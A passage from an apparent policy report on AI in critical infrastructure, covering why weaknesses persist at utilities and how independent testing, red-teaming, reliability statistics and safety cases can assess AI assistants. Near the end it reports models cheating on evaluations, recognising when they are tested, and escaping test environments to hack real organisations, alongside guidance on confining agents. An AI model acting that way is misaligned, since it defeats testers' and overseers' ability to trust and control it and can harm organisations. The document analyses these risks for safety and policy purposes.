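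CISA concluded that the leaders had misjudged both how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do. Their decision explains why the weakness was left in place at first. They later supported a remedy, but the weakness remained because of a setting that nobody tested. CISA also partly blamed software makers, whose insecure products leave infrastructure operators with costly defensive work.

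This is a single case, and it did not involve AI. The organisation volunteered for the test, so it may well have taken security more seriously than most. An infrastructure operator could respond similarly to its engineers' doubts about an AI assistant, first accepting the risk and later adding a safeguard that doesn't work.

### Who bears the loss

Sometimes a company leaves a weakness in place because fixing it would cost more than the company itself expects to lose. Suppose a utility could remove a weakness for $200,000 a year. Without the fix, the weakness will cause a blackout once in 50 years on average, costing the utility $5 million and its customers $45 million. The utility's own expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the fix looks like a waste of money. But the combined expected loss to the utility and its customers is $1 million a year, five times the cost of the fix.

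Individual managers have even less reason to act. A manager who skips the fix and leaves after four years saves the company $800,000 and has a 92% chance of being gone before a blackout happens. Ten years without a blackout wouldn't prove the decision right, because a utility with this weakness has about an 82% chance of avoiding one for that long.

These numbers are invented, but real losses spread like this. The 2003 blackout reached far beyond FirstEnergy's territory, so much of the cost fell on people who had no say in how often the company trimmed its trees. Organisations have the same incentive to cut the drills and spare staff that make an AI system safe to rely on, because the cuts save money this year and the harm may come much later.

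US state commissions usually let a private utility earn a profit on capital investment but only recover its running costs. The utility may therefore find it more attractive to buy a new control system than to pay people to check the one it has.

### A risk that nobody owns

Responsibility for a control room's AI assistant is split between several departments. Procurement chooses the product and negotiates the contract, IT secures the server it runs on, and OT engineers are responsible for the equipment it gives advice about. Each department can do its job well without anyone checking whether the advice is good.

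CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure and found that companies were often unclear about who was responsible for the risk. One participant called it a "hot potato" that executives pass to one another. Companies also struggled to separate AI safety from AI security, and were unsure how to use the US government's risk framework for AI alongside its older one for cybersecurity. These findings rest on the informed opinions of workshop participants, so they can't show how common the problems are.

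Thapa and colleagues' review for CSIRO helps to explain why known weaknesses remain despite published research and guidance. It describes four gaps that stop good ideas about AI security from becoming working safeguards. The table applies these gaps to the invented transmission company.

| Gap | What goes wrong | At the transmission company |
|---|---|---|
| From principle to procedure | Guidance names a goal, such as human oversight, but not the steps | The policy requires oversight, but the night shift has no instructions on when to stop using the assistant |
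| From prototype to infrastructure | Tools for checking AI are still prototypes or were made for office IT | The company can't find a tool that traces the assistant's sources and also works with its old control equipment |
| From experimental assumptions to operational constraints | Researchers test safeguards offline, often with full access to the model | The company can't shut down the grid for a test or look inside the vendor's model |
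| From framework to accountability | Frameworks use different terms, ask for different evidence and divide responsibility differently | Several departments comply with their own framework, and none has to check the assistant's documents |

The last gap best explains why known weaknesses persist. An infrastructure operator must reconcile separate frameworks for cybersecurity, safety, privacy, procurement, vendor management and AI. Thapa and colleagues list six duties that can remain unclear as a result: answering for the model's behaviour, approving updates, verifying where data and models come from, deciding when to fall back, coordinating with the vendor and reporting incidents.

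Suppose the vendor sends the transmission company a new version of the model. IT installs it as a routine software update. The OT engineers have a strict procedure for approving changes, but it covers only control equipment. The contract allows the vendor to update the product at any time. IT, the OT engineers and the vendor have all followed their rules, but the night shift now has an assistant that nobody has tested.

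The accountability gap is easy to check at any one company by asking IT, OT and the vendor who has the authority to switch the assistant off at three in the morning, and seeing whether they all name the same person.

### AI tools that nobody approved

*Shadow AI* is the use of AI tools that an organisation has not approved or documented. Thapa and colleagues say that staff in critical infrastructure may use public chatbots to troubleshoot equipment, write code, analyse incidents or even support operational decisions.

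An engineer who pastes a diagram of the grid into a public chatbot may save an hour, while the company bears the risk that the diagram reaches someone who would misuse it. The company also has no record of the chatbot's advice, so if bad advice contributes to a failure, an investigator may never learn that AI was involved. The engineer's incentive resembles the utility's, since the utility also benefits from taking risks that fall on its customers.

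Managers may prefer not to ask whether staff use unapproved AI tools, because they benefit from the faster work. A strict ban could make matters worse by teaching staff to hide their use. Offering an approved tool that is nearly as good would probably work better, since staff would have much less reason to use the unapproved ones. Until then, any inventory of AI will be incomplete, including those New York now requires from its utilities, because a company can't list tools it doesn't know about.

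### Utilities that can't afford the fix

The people who run a small utility may know about a weakness and want to fix it, but be unable to afford the fix. A security specialist who costs $150,000 a year adds $50 to each customer's annual bill if the utility has 3,000 customers, but only 15 cents if it has a million. The small utility may need much the same expertise as the large one, because it may buy the same products.

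CSET found that these differences in resources strongly affect how well infrastructure operators can adopt AI and manage its risks. Poorer operators lack specialists, data to train models and a voice in the wider debate about AI. CSET recommended more mutual assistance, in which utilities share staff during emergencies and help one another vet products.

Mutual assistance works well when a storm hits one region and crews can come from another. It would work less well for a fault in an AI product that every utility uses, because all the utilities would need the same few specialists at once.

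Federal help is also uncertain. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that federal cuts would disproportionately affect small, rural infrastructure operators and widen the gap between them and well-funded ones. The White House wants states to take over some of the work, but states with little money may be unable to.

### One fault in many control rooms

When utilities rely on a few vendors, their failures are more likely to happen at the same time. Suppose 50 utilities each use a different AI product, and each product has a 2% chance of a serious fault in any year. On average, one utility a year has a serious fault, and its neighbours can help. If all 50 use the same product, the average is still one a year, but there is a 2% chance each year that all 50 have the fault at once.

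The grid would be safer if some utilities paid more for an unusual product, but each utility faces the same 2% risk whichever product it buys, so none has a reason of its own to pay more.

Conventional software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines around the world cancelled flights. Thapa and colleagues expect shared AI models to create the same kind of exposure. Even companies that buy from different vendors may depend on the same model, cloud service or collection of reference documents.

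An infrastructure operator usually can't find out whether two products share a model, because vendors control access to their products and to information about their contents. Engineers have proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data and software in a product, but the tools for producing one are still immature. Although such a list would reveal a shared model, it would not show that the model behaves safely in a control room, as Thapa and colleagues point out.

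A large vendor shared by many customers can afford better engineers than 50 small vendors could, and can send a fix to every customer in a day. Sharing a vendor is most dangerous when the vendor can change every customer's system at once and no customer can test the change first. A utility could ask for a delay before each update, but a small one has little bargaining power.

In its October 2026 strategic plan, CISA promised guidance on dependence on third parties but mentioned AI only briefly, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (2026).

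### Government risk assessments with no measure of risk

Government should be able to see risks that no single company can, such as 50 utilities depending on one model. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the lead federal agency for each infrastructure sector to assess the risks of AI in that sector and report every year to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department.

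GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the first 17 assessments of AI risk, which covered 16 sectors and one subsector. Agencies had submitted all 17, but none was complete. Every assessment identified uses of AI, but most did not fully identify the risks. None measured risk by combining the likelihood of a failure with the harm it would cause. Without that measure, no agency could fully match its remedies to its risks.

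The missing measure matters because the most frequent problems may not be the most serious. An AI tool that makes a $1,000 mistake every week costs $52,000 a year, while one that causes a $500 million blackout once in 200 years costs an average of $2.5 million a year. An agency that only listed possible problems might well put the weekly mistake first.

The agencies told GAO they had only 90 days to do the assessments. GAO also blamed DHS, whose instructions had not covered everything a sound assessment needs. DHS issued a better template in August 2024 that closed some of the gaps, and it agreed to close the rest.

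DHS agreed to fix this known weakness, but GAO's recommendation is still open. DHS told GAO that it had paused the wider infrastructure policy while the government reviewed it, because of a March 2025 executive order on state and local preparedness. As of February 2026, DHS expected to finish by 31 March 2027, more than two years after GAO had asked it to act quickly.

Even a complete assessment might not be very accurate. GAO checked whether the agencies had followed the right steps, and any probabilities the agencies supplied would have been partly guesses, because nobody has a good count of AI failures in infrastructure. But writing the guesses down would at least let other people challenge them.

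### CISA's smaller staff and its turn to generalists

CISA, the agency that would help infrastructure operators act on such assessments, lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to Smalley's *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (2026). In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said the agency was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". If he meant this literally, CISA had about three-quarters of the staff it needed even before the cuts, but he was probably speaking loosely.

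Mullin promised to hire about 600 people. Geller reports that by September about 250 recruits were waiting to start, and Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, could not say when the agency would reach that total. Meanwhile, Andersen said CISA was "ruthlessly prioritizing" its work, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By November it had picked about 100 vital companies for talks about improving their security, Starks reports in *How CISA is prioritizing companies* (2026).

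On 16 September 2026, Andersen said that CISA wanted to hire infrastructure experts with broad knowledge instead of specialists in one sector. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," Andersen told reporters. Geller's *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (2026) gives limited resources as one reason for this preference. An agency with too few people for 16 sectors can move a generalist to whichever sector is in crisis, while a water specialist may be of little use in a telecoms crisis.

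Andersen had made another argument a week earlier. Geller quotes Andersen as saying that organising by sector brings together people with common problems, but may not be "the best model to use" for risks that cross sectors. The industry council for IT had become an "everything council" that included undersea cable companies, data centres and makers of operational technology.

Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, takes the opposite view in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, arguing that general principles will not be enough for 16 sectors whose risks and old equipment differ. Ewbank wants each sector's lead agency to have the authority and money to assess AI agents.

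A generalist is well placed to notice that a hospital and a power company depend on the same model, but is less likely to know which switching actions are dangerous. CISA could combine a few generalists with specialists from the sector agencies, if those agencies can still spare any. The plan looks more like a reasonable response to a staff shortage than evidence that specialists aren't needed.

CISA may also lack expertise in AI. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator now at the Cyber Threat Alliance, said the agency lacked "the bench strength" to help policymakers understand how the threat was changing, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

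### Why industry formed its own alliance

In March 2025 DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, as Federal News Network reported in *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). The council had let companies and officials discuss threats in private without breaking antitrust law. The same order ended a DHS board on AI safety and security, according to Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. DHS proposed a replacement for the council in July 2026, Geller reports in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (2026), and in September CISA was still reviewing applications from industry groups.

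By then, nine large companies had stopped waiting and launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. Utility Dive's May 2026 profile of the group lists the founders as JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AIG, AT&T, Lumen Technologies, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, Southern Company and Xcel Energy.

The federal retreat was only part of their reason. The alliance grew out of an older group for energy, finance and telecoms, whose members had long complained that each sector planned alone. A bank can prepare thoroughly for a cyberattack and still close if the power and the phones fail. The alliance's leaders want companies to plan together for a "polycrisis", such as a natural disaster and a major cyberattack hitting the same region at once.

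By September 2026 the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure had nearly fifty member companies in six sectors. It says it will share what it learns with infrastructure operators of all sizes, and its aims include finding the cyber risks that language models create (Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, 2026). In November it advised chief executives to test how their companies respond and recover, according to Geller's *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* (2026).

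An alliance of this kind is well suited to the problem of shared vendors, because its members can compare their suppliers across sectors. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have joined too, and one of the alliance's aims is to promote the "secure adoption" of language models. Companies that sell AI may be reluctant to tell their customers to wait before adopting it. They also know the most about how the products work, so the alliance would lose expertise if it left them out.

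The alliance can't fully replace the government. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Utility Dive that such groups lack the government's intelligence and protection from antitrust law. The alliance also can't compel anyone to fix anything. Its leaders say they need federal help to succeed. They also want to choose members with the resources to contribute, which will exclude most small utilities.

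### When waiting is the right decision

Infrastructure operators sometimes have good reasons to leave a weakness in place. Software updates can break things, and a power station can't easily restart its control system. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of stopping a plant if engineers install it today, and almost no chance if they test it first and install it during next month's maintenance shutdown. If the chance of an attack in the meantime is 0.1%, and an attack would do about as much harm as a failed update, waiting carries about a tenth of the risk.

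Waiting is no longer the better choice if attackers are already using the flaw and the chance of an attack rises to 5%. A good decision to wait therefore needs a review date and a tested temporary safeguard.

Caution makes even more sense for AI that a company hasn't bought yet. A utility without an AI assistant runs no risk of bad switching advice from one, and it can learn from earlier adopters' mistakes. CSET recommended that infrastructure operators be careful with newer AI, especially for sensitive or critical tasks, and first ask whether they are ready for it. Refusing AI also has drawbacks. Thapa and colleagues note that risk-averse organisations are also slow to adopt AI for defence, while attackers face no approval process.

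Voluntary cooperation has produced expertise, as well as some delay. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association says the private companies that run most infrastructure know more than the government does about how it works and what a successful attack would do. Health-ISAC's *‘Suspended animation’*, which reports this view, describes how federal cuts have undermined some of the sharing that made such knowledge useful to others. Officials who rely only on orders and penalties could lose access to that knowledge. But a company that knows how its plant can fail may still have no reason to pay for the remedy.

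### Is the problem knowledge, money or incentive?

Warnings often fail to get weaknesses fixed, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause. The managers in the 2024 CISA case had the information all along but apparently didn't believe the danger was serious until an outsider broke in.

Organisations also sometimes fail to stop an attack after being alerted to it. In August 2026 CISA published the results of two more red-team tests. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, the security team at one organisation stopped the first intrusion within minutes, while staff at the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue. Two cases aren't enough to show how much training, staffing and authority each contributed to the difference.

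Lack of money is a convincing explanation at small utilities and, in part, at CISA. It is a weaker explanation for the organisation in the 2024 report, which had already installed its filter. Turning on the filter's blocking would have taken staff time and might have interrupted some legitimate traffic, but it probably wouldn't have needed a large new budget.

Incentives could explain why well-funded companies ignore warnings, but there is little direct evidence. CISA did not publish the leaders' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether they expected others to bear the loss or underestimated it. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing similar utilities that bear different shares of the cost of an outage. If those that bear more fixed the same weaknesses sooner, incentives would be the likely reason.

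AI makes ignorance a bigger part of the problem again, and this ignorance is harder to fix. A company can find outdated software on its own server more easily than a fault in a vendor's model, and neither a larger budget nor better incentives will help much if the vendor won't let anyone examine the product.

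## What can independent testing show about AI in infrastructure?

A utility may learn little about the safety of its grid from the fact that a vendor's product passed an outside test. How much it learns depends in large part on what the testers examined, whom they answer to, and whether they ran the test long enough to catch a rare failure.

### Model, product and operation

Testers can examine the model alone, as the developer built it. They can also examine the product installed at a site, which adds the vendor's software, the company's documents and the connections to its equipment. The widest test covers the whole operation, including the staff, their procedures and the fallback.

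The transmission company's assistant could pass the two narrower tests and still fail the widest one. Suppose a laboratory asks the model 2,000 power-engineering questions, and it answers 97% correctly. Another team then sets up a copy of the product with the company's manuals and replays 300 past incidents, and every switching action the product recommends is safe. Both results are valid, but the laboratory used none of the company's documents, and the site team used documents that were sound at the time, with rested engineers reading each answer. A few weeks later the corrupted document arrives, followed by the storm. The night shift accepts the bad advice and has no rehearsed fallback. To catch this, testers would have had to plant a bad document, give a real shift dozens of alarms at once, and then switch the assistant off to see whether the shift could carry on.

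A model that scores poorly in laboratory tests may still be safe to use if a separate program blocks every switching action that would overload a line.

AI systems often work less reliably in real conditions than in tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026). The Federation adds that organisations rarely use AI in isolation from staff, processes and physical equipment. That favours testing the whole operation, but such a test is expensive, and its result holds only for the site and crews tested. Model and product tests are cheaper and still useful for rejecting bad products early.

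### Whom the tester answers to

Independent testing means testing by a party that neither built nor sells the system and does not benefit if it passes. A tester who appears to meet this definition may still depend on the vendor for the next contract, so it matters who pays for the test, who chooses the tester and who may publish the result.

The right to decide which test results to publish may matter most. Suppose a flawed product has a 30% chance of passing any one test. If the vendor hires five honest testers whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes only the passes, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass to show its customers. A utility can protect itself by choosing the tester or by insisting on seeing every report the vendor commissioned.

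Testers of the most advanced models also need the developer's permission to start. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, says that developers give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

Government testers don't need repeat business, but they can lack an outside check. Executive Order 14409 set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the order for having the same authority set the standard and verify models against it, which leaves nobody in a position to catch errors.

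To examine the transmission company's assistant, an independent tester would need access to the exact model version, the document library, the permissions, the logs and the history of updates. A tester who could only type questions into a chat window would find some errors, but couldn't tell whether the model, the documents or the vendor's software had caused them.

### From the simulator to the live grid

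Engineers usually test new control equipment in stages, and connect it to the real process only after it has passed the earlier tests. CISA and its partners recommend the same for AI in their joint guidance. Infrastructure operators should begin on equipment set aside for testing, where even crude tests are useful because engineers can repeat them quickly. They should then move to realistic systems outside production, with real controllers connected to a simulated process ("hardware in the loop"). The AI should enter production only after that, and operators should test it further there. The table gives more detail for the transmission company.

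| Stage | What the testers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation or digital twin (a software copy of the grid) | Give the assistant thousands of invented faults | The copy contains only what engineers thought to include |
| Hardware in the loop | Connect real controllers to the simulated grid and check timing and compatibility | No real staff, weather or customers |
| Shadow running | Feed the assistant live data, but show its advice to nobody on shift | Nobody sees what the advice would have caused |
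| Limited live use | Allow low-risk advice in one district, with a way to undo each action | Rare conditions may not occur during the trial |
| Retesting | Repeat the earlier stages after each update | Vendors may update faster than anyone can test |

Shadow running tests the assistant in real conditions at no risk, but the results are hard to interpret when the assistant and the staff disagree. If the assistant would have opened breaker A and the staff opened breaker B without trouble, nobody knows whether A would have worked too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the reverse problem in self-driving cars. If a safety monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary, and engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The transmission company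 would have to do this in its digital twin, and any flaw in the twin would carry over into the result.

A trial can also miss the conditions that matter. If severe storms come at random about ten times a year, a month of live use has a 43% chance of including none. One answer is to expand the assistant's role in steps, so that each period of safe operation justifies slightly more exposure. Salako and Muhammad describe work on self-driving cars that gives this approach, called "confidence bootstrapping", a statistical basis.

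*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results are evidence of reliability only for the version the engineers tested. If an assistant looks things up, that version has to include its documents. The night shift's assistant could have had the same model as on the day it passed, but if its documents had changed since then, the test results would no longer be evidence that it was reliable.

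### Red-teaming as one part of testing

*AI Red Teaming*, by two CISA officials, Spring and Bawa, defines AI red-teaming as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. It places red-teaming within testing, evaluation, verification and validation, a larger discipline that software engineers have practised for more than forty years. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need done.

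Spring and Bawa argue that AI evaluators shouldn't start from scratch, because ordinary software has similar problems. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software killed several patients in the 1980s. The fault was hard to reproduce because it appeared only when operations happened in the wrong order. An AI assistant's errors are hard to reproduce in a similar way when it gives a bad answer once and a good one the next time.

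This is sound advice for organising the work. A single testing process would have kept the transmission company's IT staff from installing a new, untested model. But verification needs a specification, and nobody can write one that fully defines good switching advice for every situation. Spring and Bawa accept that AI requires "some adaptation", but language models seem to require much more.

Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't measure how often the system will fail, because red teams try to cause failures rather than sampling ordinary shifts at random. If a red team succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean the system will be wrong 30% of the time. If all 100 attempts fail, a more skilled team might still succeed.

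### How long a test would have to run

To estimate how often a system fails, testers have to run it in realistic conditions and count the failures. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in T hours is then e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT is about 3. So if a test runs for T hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/T.

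The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test this long would have had at most a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the system is safe.

To show that a system fails less than once per million hours, a test must run for about 3 million hours without a failure, which would take about 340 years on one unit.

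| Claim to be shown | Failure-free time on one unit | On 100 units at once |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 hours | 4 months | 30 hours |
| Per 10,000 hours (roughly one a year) | 3.4 years | 13 days |
| Per 100,000 hours | 34 years | 4 months |
| Per million hours | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| Per billion hours | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

If one failure occurs, the test must run longer, for about 4.7 million hours in total (540 years on one unit), to support the claim of one failure per million hours.

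Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers would have to test it for over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. They also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In the six programs they examined, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

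Systems that make few decisions are an exception, because engineers can test them much faster than real time. The transmission company's assistant makes 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, or 25 an hour, so 3 million hours amounts to 75 million recommendations. A simulator that posed ten cases a second would get through them in 87 days. That is feasible, but the cases would have to be realistic, and somebody would have to judge 75 million answers. Butler and Finelli warned that checking whether a program's answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

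### When the assumptions fail

The 3/T rule holds only if test conditions resemble future ones. Suppose 100 utilities run the same assistant for a year, about 876,000 hours in total, without a failure. The rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 292,000 hours. But if the assistant gives dangerous advice only in a severe ice storm, and that year had none, the utilities have learned nothing about that danger. Because all 100 copies have the same fault, the next severe ice storm could trigger it in many control rooms on the same night.

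Shared faults also make a second AI less useful as a check on the first. If each gives bad advice once in 1,000 cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in a million cases. If just one in twenty of their errors has a common cause, such as the same corrupted manual, both will be wrong about once in 20,000 cases, or about 50 times as often. Butler and Finelli found that engineers couldn't safely assume independence even when separate teams wrote the programs, and that assumption is harder to justify for two products built on the same model.

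Conditions also change, as when a company connects a new solar farm or a summer is hotter than any in the training data. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used a nuclear plant's protection system to illustrate how wrong the standard assumption that test results are independent can be. If the results are related, software can be very likely to pass a long test even though its true chance of failing is unacceptably high.

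The count of operating hours starts over with each update. If 50 sites use a product and the vendor changes it every month, each version runs for only about 36,500 hours across all the sites. Even with no failures, the 3/T rule can show no better than one failure per 12,000 hours at each site, or one every 17 months. A utility that wants stronger evidence has to accept fewer updates or find other evidence.

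If a log records only the number of errors, four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four false alarms, which are annoying, or four missed faults, which might be disastrous. Salako and Muhammad show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

A model may also behave differently during testing. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and recognise when they are being evaluated. If an assistant can tell the digital twin from the real grid, millions of hours of testing in the twin might not predict its behaviour in the control room.

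### What safety cases and standards add

Testing alone can't support the strongest claims, so engineers combine it with other evidence in a *safety case*, an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The safety case breaks that overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

The transmission company might claim that its assistant cannot cause a line to overload. It could support this by showing that the assistant has no connection to the breakers, that a separate program checks each proposed action against the limits of every line, and that staff have run the grid without the assistant for a full shift. A reviewer would look for reasons the argument might be wrong. For instance, the separate program might use the same outdated map of the grid as the assistant. *Assurance 2.0*, an approach that Salako and Muhammad describe, requires a safety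 case to address such "defeaters" explicitly.

*Functional-safety standards* set how much evidence a system needs. IEC 61508, the general standard for industry, has four levels. For a safety function that runs continuously, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest fewer than one per 100 million. By the 3/T rule, one unit would have to run for 34 years without failure to demonstrate even the lowest level. Assessment under the standard therefore also covers how engineers specified, designed and checked the system, though a record of past use can count as part of the evidence.

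The car industry has had to extend its standards for AI. Its main one, ISO 26262, rates each hazard by how severe it is, how often drivers are exposed to it and how easily they can control it, and requires more rigour and independent checking for the worst. But it covers only equipment that malfunctions. A camera system that mistakes a white lorry for the sky may have no broken part, so a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but still aren't good enough. Another document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both to AI. The assistant that gave the night shift bad advice had no broken part either, and operational technology has fewer suitable standards to rely on than cars do. CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

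Good evidence from other sources can shorten a test. Zhao and colleagues' method starts with whatever limited confidence an assessor can justify beforehand and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor is already 90% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours. To become 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million hours, the assessor would need about 750,000 failure-free hours, a quarter of what the 3/T rule requires. Nobody could justify starting with 90% confidence in a language model. An assessor might justify it for a simple program that blocks overloads, because engineers can check it line by line. That is a strong reason to use the simple program to guarantee safety and to assume the AI may be wrong.

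Safety cases can also be wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that intensive and expensive analyses are often mistaken in claiming that accidents are improbable enough to authorise operation, and does not blame dishonesty. A company will naturally find its own safety case persuasive, so an independent reviewer may be as valuable for safety cases as for testing.

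### Five criteria for a working plant

Thapa and colleagues compared how researchers usually evaluate AI security with what infrastructure operators need, and proposed five criteria. The right-hand column applies them to the transmission company.

| Criterion | What researchers usually measure | What a tester could ask at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | Speed and accuracy of the detector | How many minutes pass between unsafe advice and a grid that is confirmed safe? |
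| Explainability and interpretability | Whether a technique can account for the model's output | Can the shift tell whether to trust, escalate, override or fall back? |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to one kind of attack at a time | Does the grid stay safe if a corrupted document and a misleading phone call arrive together? |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Records of where models and data came from | Can the company find a suspect document and remove it quickly? |
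| Incident response | Separate measures such as logging and monitoring | Can staff isolate the assistant, keep the evidence and carry on without it? |

The first criterion is the easiest to quantify because the total is a sum of stages. Suppose the night shift acts on the bad advice and has 30 minutes before a neighbouring line overheats.

| Stage, in minutes | Today | Detector ten times faster | Shift may act without a manager |
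|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the unsafe condition | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Check that the alert is real | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Work out what it means | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Escalate to a manager | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Get approval | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Disconnect the assistant and reverse the switching | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Confirm that the grid is within limits | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **45** | **43.2** | **27** |

The company could still lose the line after buying the faster detector, whereas changing its rules would save the line with three minutes to spare. That margin is small, so testers should report the slowest runs as well as the average. The same calculation applies to break-ins. In December 2026, CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

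Thapa and colleagues say that their criteria are not a complete compliance framework, and they set no pass marks. The right time limit may be 30 minutes for one grid and 30 seconds for another, so each infrastructure operator has to work out its own. It should do this before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever time its staff achieved.

### Who tests now

The best-known independent testers are government institutes that examine advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both date from 2023. NIST's institute has changed its name more than once and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the US government's current term for AI. Both institutes concentrate on dangerous abilities, such as hacking, whereas a utility mostly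 needs to know whether a product gives reliable advice about the utility's own equipment.

CISA's services come closer to testing the product as installed. It offers infrastructure operators penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and scans for known weaknesses. Spring and Bawa report that some partners have already asked CISA to test language models. These services mainly check for security flaws, so an assistant could pass them and still misread a manual.

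Private certifiers provide some of this testing. DNV's *AI ‘red-teaming’ for critical infrastructure industries* advertises tests of AI that balances load on a grid, predicts equipment failures in power plants or steers ships. DNV, which has long certified ships and industrial equipment, says that effective red-teaming takes significant time, expertise and specialised tools. Its customers pay for the work, so a utility should ask who commissioned a certificate and what it covers.

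In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The agencies advise giving agents only the access a task needs, building ways to stop them quickly, rehearsing for incidents, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit any weakness in their confinement. They also recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators.

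The agencies wrote the practices mainly for AI developers but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its limits, such as moving physical equipment without authorisation. They also define near misses, which federal reporting rules for infrastructure largely do not cover. The night shift's case would probably still fall outside both definitions, because the agencies treat actions that an attacker induced as instructed, and an assistant that gives bad advice from an old manual has stayed within its task.

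The agencies had a pressing reason to write about confinement. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Anyone who tests an AI agent on a copy of a power grid therefore has to make sure the agent can't reach the real grid.

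All of this testing is voluntary for utilities that buy AI products. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have urged the Trump administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory for AI, according to Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

### Cost, secrecy and too few testers

Testing is expensive, and small utilities can share only part of the cost. If a thorough test of a product costs $400,000 and 50 utilities split it, each pays $8,000. Each utility also needs its own site test, which might cost $60,000. For a utility with 3,000 customers, the shared test comes to less than $3 a customer and the site test to $20. Small utilities will be tempted to stop after the shared test, which would leave their own staff and fallback untested. Limiting what the AI may do would be more sensible, since a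 tool that only summarises shift logs doesn't need a $60,000 test.

Developers and officials also worry that publishing a test shows attackers what to evade. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, replies that cryptographers settled this question long ago, because the algorithms that protect federal computers are public and people trust them partly for that reason. Taylor helped set up NIST's institute and now runs a company that develops AI with checkable results, so he may profit if buyers demand proof.

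AI testing is only partly like cryptography. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, but a test loses its value once developers train their models on the questions. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that this may have happened if every model scores 95% on a benchmark. Testers can publish their methods and results while keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly.

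The shortage of testers is harder to solve. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a new model, often through a single shared connection that limits how much they can ask. By the 3/T rule, a tester who asks a model 1,000 questions a day for five days can show, at best, that it fails less than once in about 1,700 questions. At the transmission company's 600 recommendations a day, a model that passed this test could still make a bad one about every three days.

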